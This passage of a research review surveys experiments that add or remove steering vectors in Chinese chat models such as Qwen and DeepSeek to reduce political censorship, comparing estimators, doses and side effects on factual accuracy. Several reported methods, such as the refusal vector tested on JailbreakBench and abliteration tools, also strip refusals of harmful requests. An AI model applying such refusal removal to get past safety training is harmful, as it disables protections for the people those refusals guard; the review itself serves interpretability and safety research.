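| −1, 1 | − | −1 | −0.27 | 0.73 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | + | −3 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 1 |

The linear map in the table gets three of the four cases right, which is the most that any linear map can manage here.

The assumption that the model is undecided matters, because if the model were wrong in all four cases, the right answer could be read from p, and a linear map could reverse it. An earlier layer may also have computed x₁x₂ and stored it in another of the activation's thousands of entries, so a problem that is nonlinear in the words of a question may be linear by the last layer.

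The difference is also hard to see with small data sets. Frank trained a linear classifier on Qwen3-8B's 4,096-entry activations for 48 prompts, and it fitted even randomly shuffled labels perfectly at nearly every layer. With so many entries and so few examples, a linear adapter can memorise corrections that follow no linear rule. We can therefore tell whether gating helps only by testing on facts outside the training set, and there neither of Sanchez's adapters consistently beat the other.

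### Why an earlier vector can do more

A constant vector can fix the two Yes-or-No questions if a nonlinear layer comes after it. Suppose a gated unit adds its output, max(0, h₁) × h₂, to p. For the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), the outputs are 1 and −1. Adding (2, 0) to both activations changes the outputs to 3 and −3. The same vector therefore raises p by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in the other, as the two questions require.

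Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, give the general formula for a gated feed-forward network, the type used in Qwen and Llama models. For a small added vector v, the output changes by approximately

W_d[(φ′(g) ⊙ u) ⊙ W_g v + φ(g) ⊙ W_u v]

where g = W_g h and u = W_u h. The vector is the same for every prompt, but g and u depend on h, so its effect varies too.

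For the same reason, nonlinear routing is not necessarily hard to undo. Suppose a model refuses when r = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is above zero, where x₁ is 1 for a sensitive topic, x₂ is 1 for a prompt in Chinese, and each is otherwise 0. Then r is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 in the other three cases, which no linear function of x₁ and x₂ can reproduce. Adding the vector (−1, 0) to (x₁, x₂) before r is computed removes the refusal and leaves r at 0 in the other three cases. Subtracting 1 from r afterwards would also remove the refusal, but it would change r to −1 in the other three.

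In principle, constant shifts can be very powerful. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a wide enough network with random, frozen weights can approximate any continuous function by learning only its biases, the constants added to each unit's input. In one test, a network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks using the same weights for all seven and a different set of biases for each. However, the theorem establishes only that such a network exists, and its proof requires enormous widths. A steering vector is also more limited, because it can shift the units only in combinations that the existing weights allow.

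In trained language models, the effect of a constant vector comes to vary between inputs. Sinii and colleagues measured the shift their vectors caused at each token in later layers and compared it with the average shift. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the vector was added, then declined but stayed above 0.3.

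How much a layer's Jacobian varies between prompts depends on the layer. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares each layer's Jacobians across prompts. On one measure, their similarity reaches about 0.8 in early and late layers but is lower in the middle layers, where experimenters often add steering vectors. *First-Order Steering* (2026) computes an approximate steering effect for each prompt and averages the results into one vector. It argues that this average should fit individual prompts better when the Jacobian varies less between them.

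Steering refusal seems to rely on only some of the model's nonlinearity. Attention uses a nonlinear function to compute weights that set how much each token draws from earlier ones. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze these weights at their unsteered values while steering refusal in three model families, and steering lost only 8.83 per cent of its performance. The vectors worked mainly by changing the content that attention passed along. However, the feed-forward layers could still respond nonlinearly, and the result may not carry over to state-aligned answers, where the model has to produce a particular fact.

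Sanchez's comparison changes both the type of intervention and where it is applied. He added his vectors partway through the network, before further nonlinear layers, and his adapters after the last layer. An adapter at the end has to make its own effect depend on the input, but a fixed vector added earlier can have an input-dependent effect because the later layers are nonlinear. So even if the routing is nonlinear, that alone does not explain why the vectors failed.

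### Removing an entangled direction

A small example shows the damage entanglement can cause when an experimenter removes a direction. Suppose the activation has one axis for policy (the tendency to censor) and one for knowledge of the topic. A censored prompt sits at (5, 5). The experimenter estimates the censorship direction as v̂ = (0.8, 0.6), a unit vector that points partly along the knowledge axis.

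The prompt's component along v̂ is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Removing it subtracts 7v̂ = (5.6, 4.2) and leaves (−0.6, 0.8), which eliminates the policy signal but also 84 per cent of the knowledge. Adding a negative multiple of v̂ likewise removes 0.75 units of knowledge for each unit of policy. If the experimenter knew the knowledge axis, she could first remove that component from v̂. Removing the prompt's component along the remaining vector would then give (0, 5).

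At a dose of 8, removal subtracts 56v̂ = (44.8, 33.6) and leaves (−39.8, −28.6). The component along v̂ goes from 7 to −49, so it is reversed and seven times as large. Frank tested doses from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B, and refusals disappeared at 8.

A high dose can do damage even without entanglement. If v̂ were (1, 0), pointing purely along policy, a dose of 8 would take the prompt to (−35, 5). The knowledge entry would be unchanged, but such a large move can still spoil the text. Wrong facts after a strong intervention could therefore come from entanglement or from the size of the dose. Wrong facts at a dose of 1, which only reduces the component along v̂ to zero, would be better evidence of entanglement.

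*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlap between directions also makes steering unpredictable from one prompt to the next. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different changes in concepts can produce the same difference between two activations. With concept directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), a difference of (1, 1) could mean that the first two concepts changed by 1 each or that the third changed by about 1.4. Gao and colleagues conclude that two vectors equally close to the ideal direction for a prompt can have different effects, and that an experimenter cannot tell from the measured difference alone which will work. Their account treats every concept as linear, so uneven results across prompts are not enough to show nonlinearity.

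### Five reasons a vector can fail

A failed steering vector could have any of five causes, and each has a different remedy.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled | The vector changes the behaviour and also something else, such as knowledge of the topic | A direction with the unwanted part taken out |
| Multidimensional | Different topics or questions need different directions | Several vectors |
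| Input-dependent | Different prompts need moves of different size or opposite sign | A correction that reads the activation, which may be linear |
| Nonlinear | No linear function of the activation gives the right correction | A gated adapter, or a vector at an earlier layer |
| Badly estimated | A good vector exists, but the experimenter has not found it | Better prompts, or another layer or dose |

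Censorship can depend on different directions for different topics. If censorship of Tiananmen depends on (1, 0) and censorship of Xinjiang on (0, 1), the average vector is (0.5, 0.5). It gives each topic half the push it needs and an equal push in a direction that topic doesn't depend on. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports something similar on ordinary steering tasks. About 42 per cent of the variance in direction reflected real differences in how a concept appeared from one question to another, and no method of building a single vector removed it.

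Frank's work shows how easily an estimate of the similarity between two directions can go wrong. With eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the safety direction in Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, seemed almost the same as the political one, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. With 120 pairs, the similarity was 0.06. Using more pairs did not always make the estimate reliable. In GLM-4-9B, the larger set gave 0.93 at an early layer, but this fell to 0.16 when Frank defined the political direction with a different set of questions.

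Random error is a less likely explanation for steering problems in Qwen3-8B. From layer 12 onwards, the model's political direction hardly changed when Frank resampled his 24 political and 24 control prompts (cosine similarities were above 0.95). But resampling cannot detect a poor contrast, such as one that mixes topic with censorship. Small errors can also matter. Azizi and colleagues improved steered text in every condition they tested by removing a component that made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length.

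Braun attributes unreliable steering to using a simple linear method on behaviours that the model often represents nonlinearly. His main evidence is that vectors work less reliably when the differences between training pairs point in different directions, or when the two classes overlap along the vector. But a behaviour with several linear directions, or a badly chosen set of prompts, would produce the same pattern.

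Training a vector directly on the score f, instead of taking a mean difference, can narrow the possibilities if the layer and facts stay the same. If the trained vector works on new facts where the mean difference failed, estimation was the problem. If it fails, the next step is to train a linear adapter and a gated one at that layer. If both work, that suggests the correction depends on the input or needs several directions. If only the gated one works, that is evidence that the correction has to be nonlinear at that layer.

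## Experiments that add a steering vector to censored models

Three teams have added steering vectors to censored chat models and reported more open answers. In the clearest success, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model went from refusing or deflecting 92 per cent of sensitive prompts about Chinese politics to 24 per cent, while still refusing 99 per cent of harmful requests. These experiments show that fixed vectors can reduce political censorship. They provide less evidence about whether the vectors make answers more truthful, because only one team checked the answers against a list of facts.

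### A vector for refusal

Arditi and colleagues built their vector by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, which left open whether it stood for harm or for refusal. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, sorted prompts by how strongly the model refused them. For each prompt x, they sampled five continuations of 15 tokens and gave each continuation s a score f(s) by matching phrases. "I cannot" scores 1, "As an AI" scores 0.5 and "Sure" scores −1. A continuation with no known phrase scores −0.5, and one that mixes refusal with compliance scores 0. The prompt's refusal score is the sum of these, weighted by the probability of each continuation:

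refusal(x) = Σ p(s|x) f(s)

They then divided the prompts into refused, answered and uncertain groups. They averaged the activations of the refused prompts relative to the uncertain group, giving stronger refusals more weight, and did the same for the answered prompts. They scaled both averages to length 1 and subtracted one from the other. They chose the layer partly by how closely a prompt's position along the vector tracked its refusal score.

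The intervention combines direction removal with addition. It first moves the activation along the vector to the average position of the middle group, then adds a fixed multiple of the vector. Suppose the middle group sits at 4 and the added step is −3. A refused prompt at 7 and an answered prompt at 2 both end up at 1, so the first moves by 6 and the second by 1. Plain addition would have moved both by the same amount, even though the model already answered the second prompt.

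Cyberey and Evans tested eight chat models, four of them Chinese. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, steering cut Qwen2.5-7B's average probability of refusing from 0.91 to 0.06. Steering worked least well on the older Qwen-7B, where the probability fell from 0.94 to 0.16. Steering in the opposite direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of refusing harmless instructions from 0.01 to 1.00, and intermediate steering strengths gave intermediate probabilities. These benchmarks contain harmful requests, borderline requests and everyday instructions, so the results show that the vector controls refusal in Chinese models, but not that it removes political censorship.

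### A vector for skipped reasoning

The same paper studies something closer to political censorship in its work on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. Cyberey and Evans gave three of these distilled models 1,455 prompts that a Chinese developer would probably censor.

The 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning on 75 per cent of the sensitive prompts, closing the reasoning section as soon as it opened. It did so on only 5 per cent of harmful prompts and 2 per cent of harmless ones. Nearly all its refusals of sensitive prompts came without reasoning. On 44 per cent of the sensitive prompts, it skipped the reasoning but used no refusal phrase, and these answers often followed the government's line. Cyberey and Evans call this pattern "thought suppression".

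After the marker that opens the reasoning section, a double line break means the model is about to close the section, and a single line break means it is about to reason. The difference between the two probabilities gives a score from −1 to 1 without any sampling or phrase matching. Cyberey and Evans used this score in place of the refusal score to compute a second vector in the same way. Adding a negative multiple of this vector made reasoning more likely, and adding a positive multiple made it less likely.

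*Steering the CensorShip* measured this effect on the next token and offered political answers only as examples. Its web post, which has the same title, includes several in full. The unsteered 7B model refused to answer when asked what happened in China on 4 June 1989. At a dose of −1.6, it reasoned at length, then described pro-democracy demonstrations, tanks and deaths. But it wrote that the protests began on 4 June, when they had begun in April, and it listed rubber bullets and horses among the force used but not live gunfire.

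When asked for arguments for Taiwan's independence, the model gave different answers at different steering strengths. Without steering, it wrote that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. At −0.5, it reasoned first but proposed making Taiwan a "special province of China". At −1.5, it argued for independence, but its reasoning included the false claim that Taiwan won international recognition as an independent nation in 1971, the year the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing.

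Restoring the reasoning did not always end the refusal. When asked for code words to criticise Xi Jinping, the model at −1.5 reasoned that the request might be harmful and declined. It began to suggest words only at −2.5. Casademunt and colleagues found that turning reasoning on in Qwen3-32B made no real difference to honesty scores, which averaged 42.1 out of 100 with reasoning and 42.8 without.

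A simpler way to make the distilled models reason is to start the reply with the opening marker and a single line break, as DeepSeek recommends. This forces the same first token that the vector makes more likely. An experiment would have to compare the political answers under both methods to show that the vector does more than this.

### Political refusals in an 80-billion-parameter model

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tested steering vectors on political prompts, mainly using Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. They found that phrase matching did not work on this model because it often gives a state-aligned answer instead of refusing.

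They therefore used another language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as a judge. It labels each of five answers to a prompt, with z = 1 for a refusal and z = −1 otherwise. State-aligned answers, deflections and omissions all count as refusals. Each answer gets a weight w, which is larger if the model found its tokens more probable, and the weights sum to 1. The prompt's refusal score is

c(x) = Σ wₖzₖ

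If the five answers have equal weights and the judge labels four as refusals, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The refusal rates below are the percentages of prompts that score above zero.

The team compared four ways of estimating the vector. The plain mean difference is Δ, the average activation on refused prompts minus the average on answered ones. A second method follows Cyberey and Evans in weighting prompts by their refusal scores and measuring from a neutral group. The other two methods add ridge regularisation to these. In its simplest form, the ridge version replaces Δ with

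v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

and then scales v to length 1. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on answered prompts, which records how much they vary in each direction. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number, which the team set at 0.01.

If the entries of the activation vary independently, the formula divides each entry of Δ by its variance plus λ. Suppose Δ = (3, 1), λ = 0.01, and the answered prompts have a variance of 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second. Scaled to length 1, the plain vector is (0.95, 0.32). The ridge version is (3/9.01, 1/1.01), which scales to (0.32, 0.95) and so points mostly along the second entry. The first entry may vary so much because some prompts ask for code and others for conversation, and the formula gives less weight to a difference there. Without λ, the formula would divide by zero in any direction in which the answered prompts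 did not vary, and a few hundred prompts leave many such directions in a large model.

The ridge formula resembles Fisher's criterion, but uses the spread of only one group. It favours directions that reliably separate refused prompts from answered ones. This helps detect a concept, but may not help change the model's behaviour.

The team also used two sets of training prompts. The narrow set contrasts 579 sensitive questions about China with 562 ordinary questions about the country. The broad set has 1,497 sensitive prompts and 3,712 others, including mathematics, code and everyday conversation. An automatic search selected the dose and number of layers for each method. The search also included an intervention like Cyberey and Evans's, which first resets the activation's position, but it selected plain addition every time. The results are therefore for strictly fixed vectors, with one for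 each steered layer.

| Training prompts | Method | Layers steered | Dose | Political refusals | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No steering | 0 | – | 92.35% | 99% |
| Narrow | Mean difference | 4 | −0.5 | 33.24% | 81% |
| Narrow | Ridge | 4 | −0.75 | 27.06% | 82% |
| Narrow | Weighted | 8 | −0.25 | 55.00% | 91% |
| Narrow | Weighted ridge | 8 | −0.25 | 47.35% | 90% |
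| Broad | Mean difference | 4 | −1.0 | 58.82% | 92% |
| Broad | Ridge | 4 | −2.0 | 67.07% | 87% |
| Broad | Weighted | 8 | −0.25 | 33.73% | 84% |
| Broad | Weighted ridge | 16 | −0.15 | 23.82% | 99% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues consider a political refusal rate of 30 to 40 per cent a reasonable target, because some of the 340 test prompts ask for help with insurrection or acts that carry severe legal penalties. By that standard, the weighted ridge vector removed political refusal completely.

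With the plain mean difference on the broad set as the steering vector, the model still refused 59 per cent of the test prompts, even at twice the dose that worked with the narrow set. Linear steering did much better in the same model with either a tighter contrast or a different estimator, so an experimenter who had tried only the first vector might have concluded that the method works poorly on political censorship. That vector probably did worse because subtracting an average over mathematics and code from an average over Chinese politics leaves a good deal of subject matter in the result.

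Ridge regularisation alone did not repair the failure, and on the broad set it made the result slightly worse, at 67 per cent. Most of the improvement came from weighting. Adding ridge to the weighted method cut refusals by another 10 points and restored the model's refusal of harmful requests from 84 to 99 per cent.

The team's explanation is that the neutral prompts in the broad set provide a stable reference point. This cannot fully explain the winning method's result, because its formula subtracts the neutral average from both group averages. The neutral average therefore cancels out of Δ and can affect only the covariance term. The number of layers may also matter. The winning vectors made small changes at 16 layers, while the plain mean difference made larger ones at four. The search treated each method fairly, but the table compares combinations of estimator, layers and dose, so it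 does not isolate the effect of the estimator.

### Side effects and the two small models

In the 80B model, the best configuration hardly affected accuracy on school mathematics (96.7 per cent before and 96.1 after) or on questions about health. Accuracy fell most on university-level engineering questions, from 76.9 to 67.7 per cent. The vector may overlap with something the model needs for engineering, or the combined change across 16 layers may have been too large.

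Safety weakened more in two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. In the version that answers directly, the weighted ridge method cut political refusals from 89 to 33 per cent, but it also cut refusals of harmful requests from 99 to 55 per cent. In the version that reasons first, political refusals fell from 81 to 35 per cent and refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 78 per cent. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent different kinds of refusal similarly, whereas the 80B model has enough capacity to represent them separately.

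These losses are a sign that political and safety refusals are entangled, but model size may not be the only cause. The 80B model also refused fewer harmful requests, 81 per cent, when steered with the plain vector from the narrow set. Since the model was the same, that overlap must have come partly from the choice of vector and dose. A better contrast might also reduce the damage in the small models, but García-Ferrero and colleagues report only one configuration for each.

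The vector's selectivity also depended on its strength. When the team reversed it in the 80B model to create refusals, the refusal rate on questions about politics around the world rose from 25 to nearly 50 per cent, with little effect on general prompts. A stronger vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, with a modest effect on general prompts. Pushing the rate towards 100 per cent made the model refuse most general prompts as well.

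A vector with thousands of sizeable entries is still one direction, just as (0.6, 0.8) is one direction with two non-zero entries. García-Ferrero and colleagues think their vector complicates the idea of a single refusal direction, because its ten largest entries account for only 1.9 per cent of its total magnitude. That figure shows that the vector is spread over many entries, but it does not show how many directions refusal needs.

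The test itself has more serious limits. The team acknowledges that it did not measure factual accuracy, so a fluent answer with invented facts could count as a success. The same judge labelled the training prompts, helped to choose the dose and scored the results. If it tended to misclassify a certain style of evasion as an answer, the search would have favoured vectors that produce that style. The test prompts also come from the same collection as most of the sensitive training prompts, which a language model wrote as variations on a set of seed questions. The test may therefore not show how well the vectors work on censored topics absent from the training prompts.

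### Honesty steering and true facts

Casademunt and colleagues measured accuracy using their 90 questions and list of known facts. Their steering vector was based on honesty rather than censorship. They used 306 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model to be truthful and the other told it to be deceptive, each followed by the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. To get the vector, they subtracted the average activation under the deceptive instructions from the average under the honest ones.

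Nothing in these pairs was about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, so any facts about those subjects in the steered answers must have come from the model. Both sides of each pair also discuss the same topic, which avoids mixing topic with censorship.

The table compares steering with the three methods that Casademunt and colleagues found most reliable. Few-shot prompting begins the conversation with 16 questions on unrelated subjects, each answered truthfully. Honesty fine-tuning trains the model on honest examples unrelated to China. Document completion uses the "Unbiased AI" text without the chat template. The honesty score runs from 0 to 100. An answer counts as containing a falsehood if it contradicts a known fact.

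| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | True facts stated | Answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | True facts stated | Answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% | 17.2 | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Honesty steering | 59.5 | 61.8% | 24.8% | 25.9 | 23.0% | 46.4% |
| Few-shot prompting | 66.1 | 72.3% | 20.7% | 25.8 | 33.7% | 48.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 55.4% | 32.9% | 40.2 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
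| Document completion | 62.9 | 53.5% | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.2% | 29.4% |

In Qwen3-32B, steering raised the honesty score by 17 points, about 70 per cent of the gain from few-shot prompting and well above the gain from fine-tuning. Ten pooled answers to each question contained 85 per cent of the facts with steering, 86 per cent with few-shot prompting and 69 per cent without any intervention.

This is the best evidence that a fixed vector can correct false answers as well as reduce refusals. The 32B model refused only 6.4 per cent of the time without steering and 2.2 per cent with it, so fewer refusals can account for only a small part of the gain. Excluding refusals, the share of answers containing a falsehood fell from about 39 to 25 per cent.

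The smaller model, which reads images as well as text, improved much less. Steering cut its refusals from 17.6 to 9.7 per cent and brought out more true facts, but 46 per cent of its answers still contained a falsehood. Among non-refusals, that share fell only from about 55 to 51 per cent. Fine-tuning got more than twice as many true facts out of the same model, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the poor result.

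A limited search might explain the smaller model's result. Casademunt and colleagues tried steering at two depths in each model, halfway and three-quarters of the way through, with two strengths at each, and chose among these four settings using ten development questions. Strengths above 2 began to degrade the text. García-Ferrero and colleagues steered up to 16 layers at once and argue that small changes at several layers are necessary, so a wider search might have found a better setting. The honesty vector may also have been a poor match for how the smaller model censors.

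The direction of the steering vector seems to matter. Casademunt and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the activations at the same depths, and it helped so little that they left it out of the main comparison. They had reason to check whether any disturbance might weaken the censorship, because few-shot prompting with random chat also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more honest. A random vector of the same length as the steering vector, held fixed for the whole answer, would be a closer control.

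Their lie-detection results are another reason not to judge a vector by how well it separates examples. They trained probes on the same kind of honest and deceptive pairs to classify the models' answers about China. The probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on truthful and untruthful answers, was 71 per cent in the 32B model and 83 per cent in the smaller one. The probe was therefore more accurate in the smaller model, where steering worked less well, although that model gave few truthful answers to test it on.

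Casademunt and colleagues did not test steering on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 or the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 because of the models' size. Few-shot prompting raised DeepSeek-R1's honesty score from 15 to 77, so that model has plenty of suppressed knowledge that a steering vector could bring out. No method that Casademunt and colleagues tried completely eliminated false answers in any model.

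### Comparing results with different measures

García-Ferrero and colleagues report a refusal rate of 92 per cent for their 80B model before steering, while Casademunt and colleagues report 6 per cent for Qwen3-32B. The gap is partly due to the questions, because Casademunt and colleagues chose ones that tend to draw falsehoods. The two papers also define refusal differently. Casademunt's grader counts an answer as a refusal only if it gives no information about the topic, so a state-aligned answer with any factual content is checked for accuracy instead. García-Ferrero's judge would count the same answer as a refusal.

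A fall in one measure is therefore weak evidence of a change in the other. The steered answer about 4 June 1989 engages with the question and criticises the government's use of force, so García-Ferrero's judge would probably count it as a success. Casademunt's grader would credit the true parts but could also mark the answer as containing a falsehood, because it gets the start of the protests wrong.

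Each vector also had a different target (refusal, skipped reasoning, political non-compliance or honesty), and each changed its target in at least some models. Only the honesty vector was tested for factual accuracy, and its target was the closest to what that test measures. García-Ferrero's vectors might bring out as many true facts as the honesty vector, or they might mostly replace state-aligned answers with confabulation. Scoring them on Casademunt's questions, in the same model as the honesty vector, would show which.

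Sanchez tried 30 steering configurations and none corrected suppressed facts, but this does not directly contradict these successes. He measured whether the model preferred a particular true completion to a particular false one, and a vector could fail to change that preference even if it made longer answers more accurate on average. His result applies to the vectors and models he tested, and the gain in Qwen3-32B shows that a fixed vector can sometimes recover suppressed facts.

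## Experiments that remove a direction, and the loss of facts in Qwen3-8B

Removing a direction from a censored model can end its refusals without making its answers true. This happened in a weekend project on Alibaba's Qwen2 in June 2024. In March 2026 Frank reported that when he removed Qwen3-8B's political direction, the model named Pearl Harbor in answers about Tiananmen. He concluded that the direction encodes facts as well as policy, but the doses he used allow another explanation.

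### Fewer refusals, same government line

*An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* describes a 2024 project that started from about 95 questions that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 chat model reliably refused in English. Removing a single refusal direction, at layer 16 according to the model card *Qwen2 7B Instruct deccp*, reduced refusals from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent.

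The new English answers tended to match the model's existing answers in Chinese, where it refused the same questions far less often. Asked about the camps in Xinjiang, the unmodified model refused in English but answered in Chinese that the camps were a lie. After the edit, it gave that answer in English too. The direction controlled whether the model answered, and when it did answer, it gave the government's account. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) similarly reports that removing the refusal direction from a Qwen model ended all its refusals of questions about 1989, but the model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

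The unmodified Qwen2 also made up facts. When asked in Chinese about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in 2022, it described a woman who escaped an arranged marriage in the 1930s. The edit is therefore not always the cause when an edited model gives a false answer. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) later compared the project's code, DECCP, with three other removal tools on 16 chat models.

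### Frank's set-up

Frank built his political direction from 24 sensitive questions on six topics (Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong and Covid) and 24 matched questions about subjects outside Chinese politics. At each layer, he took the mean difference between the two sets' activations at the last token.

He then cleaned the vector by removing its overlap with five areas he wanted to protect: mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. For each area, he ran eight prompts and recorded the average activation and the main axis along which the activations varied. He used regression to subtract the part of the political vector that these ten reference vectors could reproduce, which cut the overlap from about 7 per cent to about zero. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the one model for which he logged both versions at every layer, the raw and cleaned vectors gave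 identical refusal rates. He did not include knowledge of history among the protected areas, so the cleaning did nothing specific to keep facts about Tiananmen out of the vector.

He removed the direction from Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini. He tried doses of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 at 12 layers in Qwen3-8B. Removal worked best about 40 to 65 per cent of the way through the networks. Earlier layers needed larger doses, and later ones responded less.

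As controls, Frank removed a sentiment direction, a formality direction and a random direction, each at six layers, from these four models and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B refused 17 of 72 questions before any removal, and no control changed that count by more than two. He writes that removing the political direction ended all refusals in every model.

The Qwen3-8B result is decent evidence that the choice of direction matters, but the random control is weak. Activations here have 4,096 dimensions, so the component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, and removing it barely changes the activation. A stricter control would move the activation in a random direction by the same distance that removing the political direction moves it.

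The other models had few refusals to remove. At baseline, GLM-4-9B refused 5 of 48 questions, Phi-4-mini 3 and DeepSeek-R1-7B 2. The largest control effect in DeepSeek-R1-7B was also 2 questions, and one control raised Phi-4-mini's refusals from 3 to 7.

### Three models with little to correct

Human raters coded 96 English-language answers from GLM, DeepSeek and Phi, 32 for each condition, pooled across the models.

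| Answers (out of 32) | Unmodified | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No answer in any condition named a wrong event. Frank takes this as evidence that the direction controls whether these three models apply the censorship policy, and that removing it leaves their factual knowledge intact, so they answer correctly.

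The table supports only the weaker claim that removal at the doses Frank used (he gives none for this table) did not severely damage these models' knowledge of the events. Accurate answers rose from 46.9 to 53.1 per cent, a difference of two answers. At most one of the 32 answers from the unmodified models was a refusal, so there was almost no refusal to remove. Removing the safety direction, which Frank built from harmful and harmless requests, produced 25 answers that were at least partly factual, against 24 for the political direction and 20 for no intervention. These samples are too small to distinguish the effects of removing the political and safety directions.

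Chinese-language questions would have been a better test, because DeepSeek-R1-7B gave mostly state-aligned answers to them in Frank's audit, so an intervention had many answers to correct. But Frank reports results only for control directions on these questions.

### Wrong events in Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B behaved quite differently. The table pools answers from the whole range of doses.

| Answers | Political direction removed (96 answers) | Safety direction removed (48 answers) |
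|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Some answers named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, or Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation in the 1950s to criticise the Party. Answers with a wrong date usually named Tiananmen but got the year wrong.

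Frank writes in the text that 72 per cent of the answers substituted a wrong event or date, but those two rows add up to 59 per cent. The total reaches roughly 72 only if generic filler is included. The difference matters because his raters agreed least on filler when they coded the three-model panel (Cohen's kappa 0.36, against 0.88 for accurate answers). Giving a vague answer is also a different failure from giving a false one, such as placing a massacre in Hawaii. Even at 59 per cent, the damage is severe, and only about one answer in a hundred was accurate.

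Frank attributes the loss of facts to entanglement. He argues that in Qwen3-8B, the direction that marks a question as sensitive also carries the knowledge that Tiananmen is in China, that the protests took place in 1989 and that students took part. Removing the direction therefore removes this knowledge too. He treats this as peculiar to Qwen3-8B, because the other three models named no wrong events.

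The safety column, his main comparison within the model, makes it less likely that the wrong events appeared simply because large interventions broke the model. Garbled text was nearly as common in that column, but wrong events did not appear there. However, the two removals probably did not move the activations equally far. A question about Tiananmen should have a larger component along a direction built from such questions than along one built from requests for malware, so removing the first direction at the same dose would cause a bigger shift. The safety removal also left 58 per cent of answers refused or evasive, so the facts may have survived partly because that removal had less effect.

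### What the direction detects

Frank's probes on the same activations perfectly separated sensitive questions from controls at every layer he tested in all nine models. This accuracy means very little, because probes separating food from technology, or geography from music, were just as accurate in Qwen3-8B.

He then trained each probe on five of the six political topics and tested it on the sixth. At its best layer, Qwen3-8B scored 97.9 per cent, while GLM-4-9B scored 91.7 per cent and both Qwen3.5 models scored 100 per cent. In a similar test, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. The models therefore represent something that the sensitive topics share.

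The probe may be detecting either political sensitivity or China as a topic. All the sensitive questions were about Chinese politics and the controls were about other subjects, so a probe that detected only the country would also pass the held-out test.

A follow-up paper gives some evidence that scores along the political direction reflect more than a prompt's subject. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank measured these scores at layer 16 of Qwen3-8B for prompts containing the same sensitive keyword. A prompt about tourism scored 6.2 and an openly political one 8.2. But the score did not determine whether the model refused. It gave a factual reply to one prompt that scored 8.19 and refused another that scored 7.76. Yi-1.5-9B is a clearer case, since it never refused a political question in English even though probes identified political content in its activations with high accuracy.

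### Entanglement or overshoot

A dose of 1 removes the whole component, but Frank's sweep on Qwen3-8B started at 2, which reverses it. The sweep went up to 20, which reverses the component and makes it 19 times as large. The table pools answers from the whole range, so the Pearl Harbor answers may have appeared at every dose or only at the highest ones. Frank says that text became less coherent at 20.

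An appendix repeats the test with ten new questions, because half of the eight Tiananmen questions in the original test had also been in the training set. Qwen3-8B refused none of the new questions even before the direction was removed, so the replication could not show that removal ends refusals. It also counts only refusals and does not check what the answers said. The appendix selects the smallest dose that ends refusal at each layer. From layer 12 onwards, a dose of 2 was enough for the two Tiananmen questions used to choose it, although according to the methods section most refusals persisted at 2 and ended at 8.

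Even a dose of 1 may go too far. At layer 16, the political prompt scored 8.2 and the harmless tourism prompt 6.2, so they were only 2 units apart but both far from zero. If the vector from the March experiments gives similar scores, removing it at a dose of 1 would take the political prompt to 0, well past the tourism prompt. A dose of 8 would take it to about −57. Moving the prompt only as far as the average score of the control questions would be a much gentler intervention.

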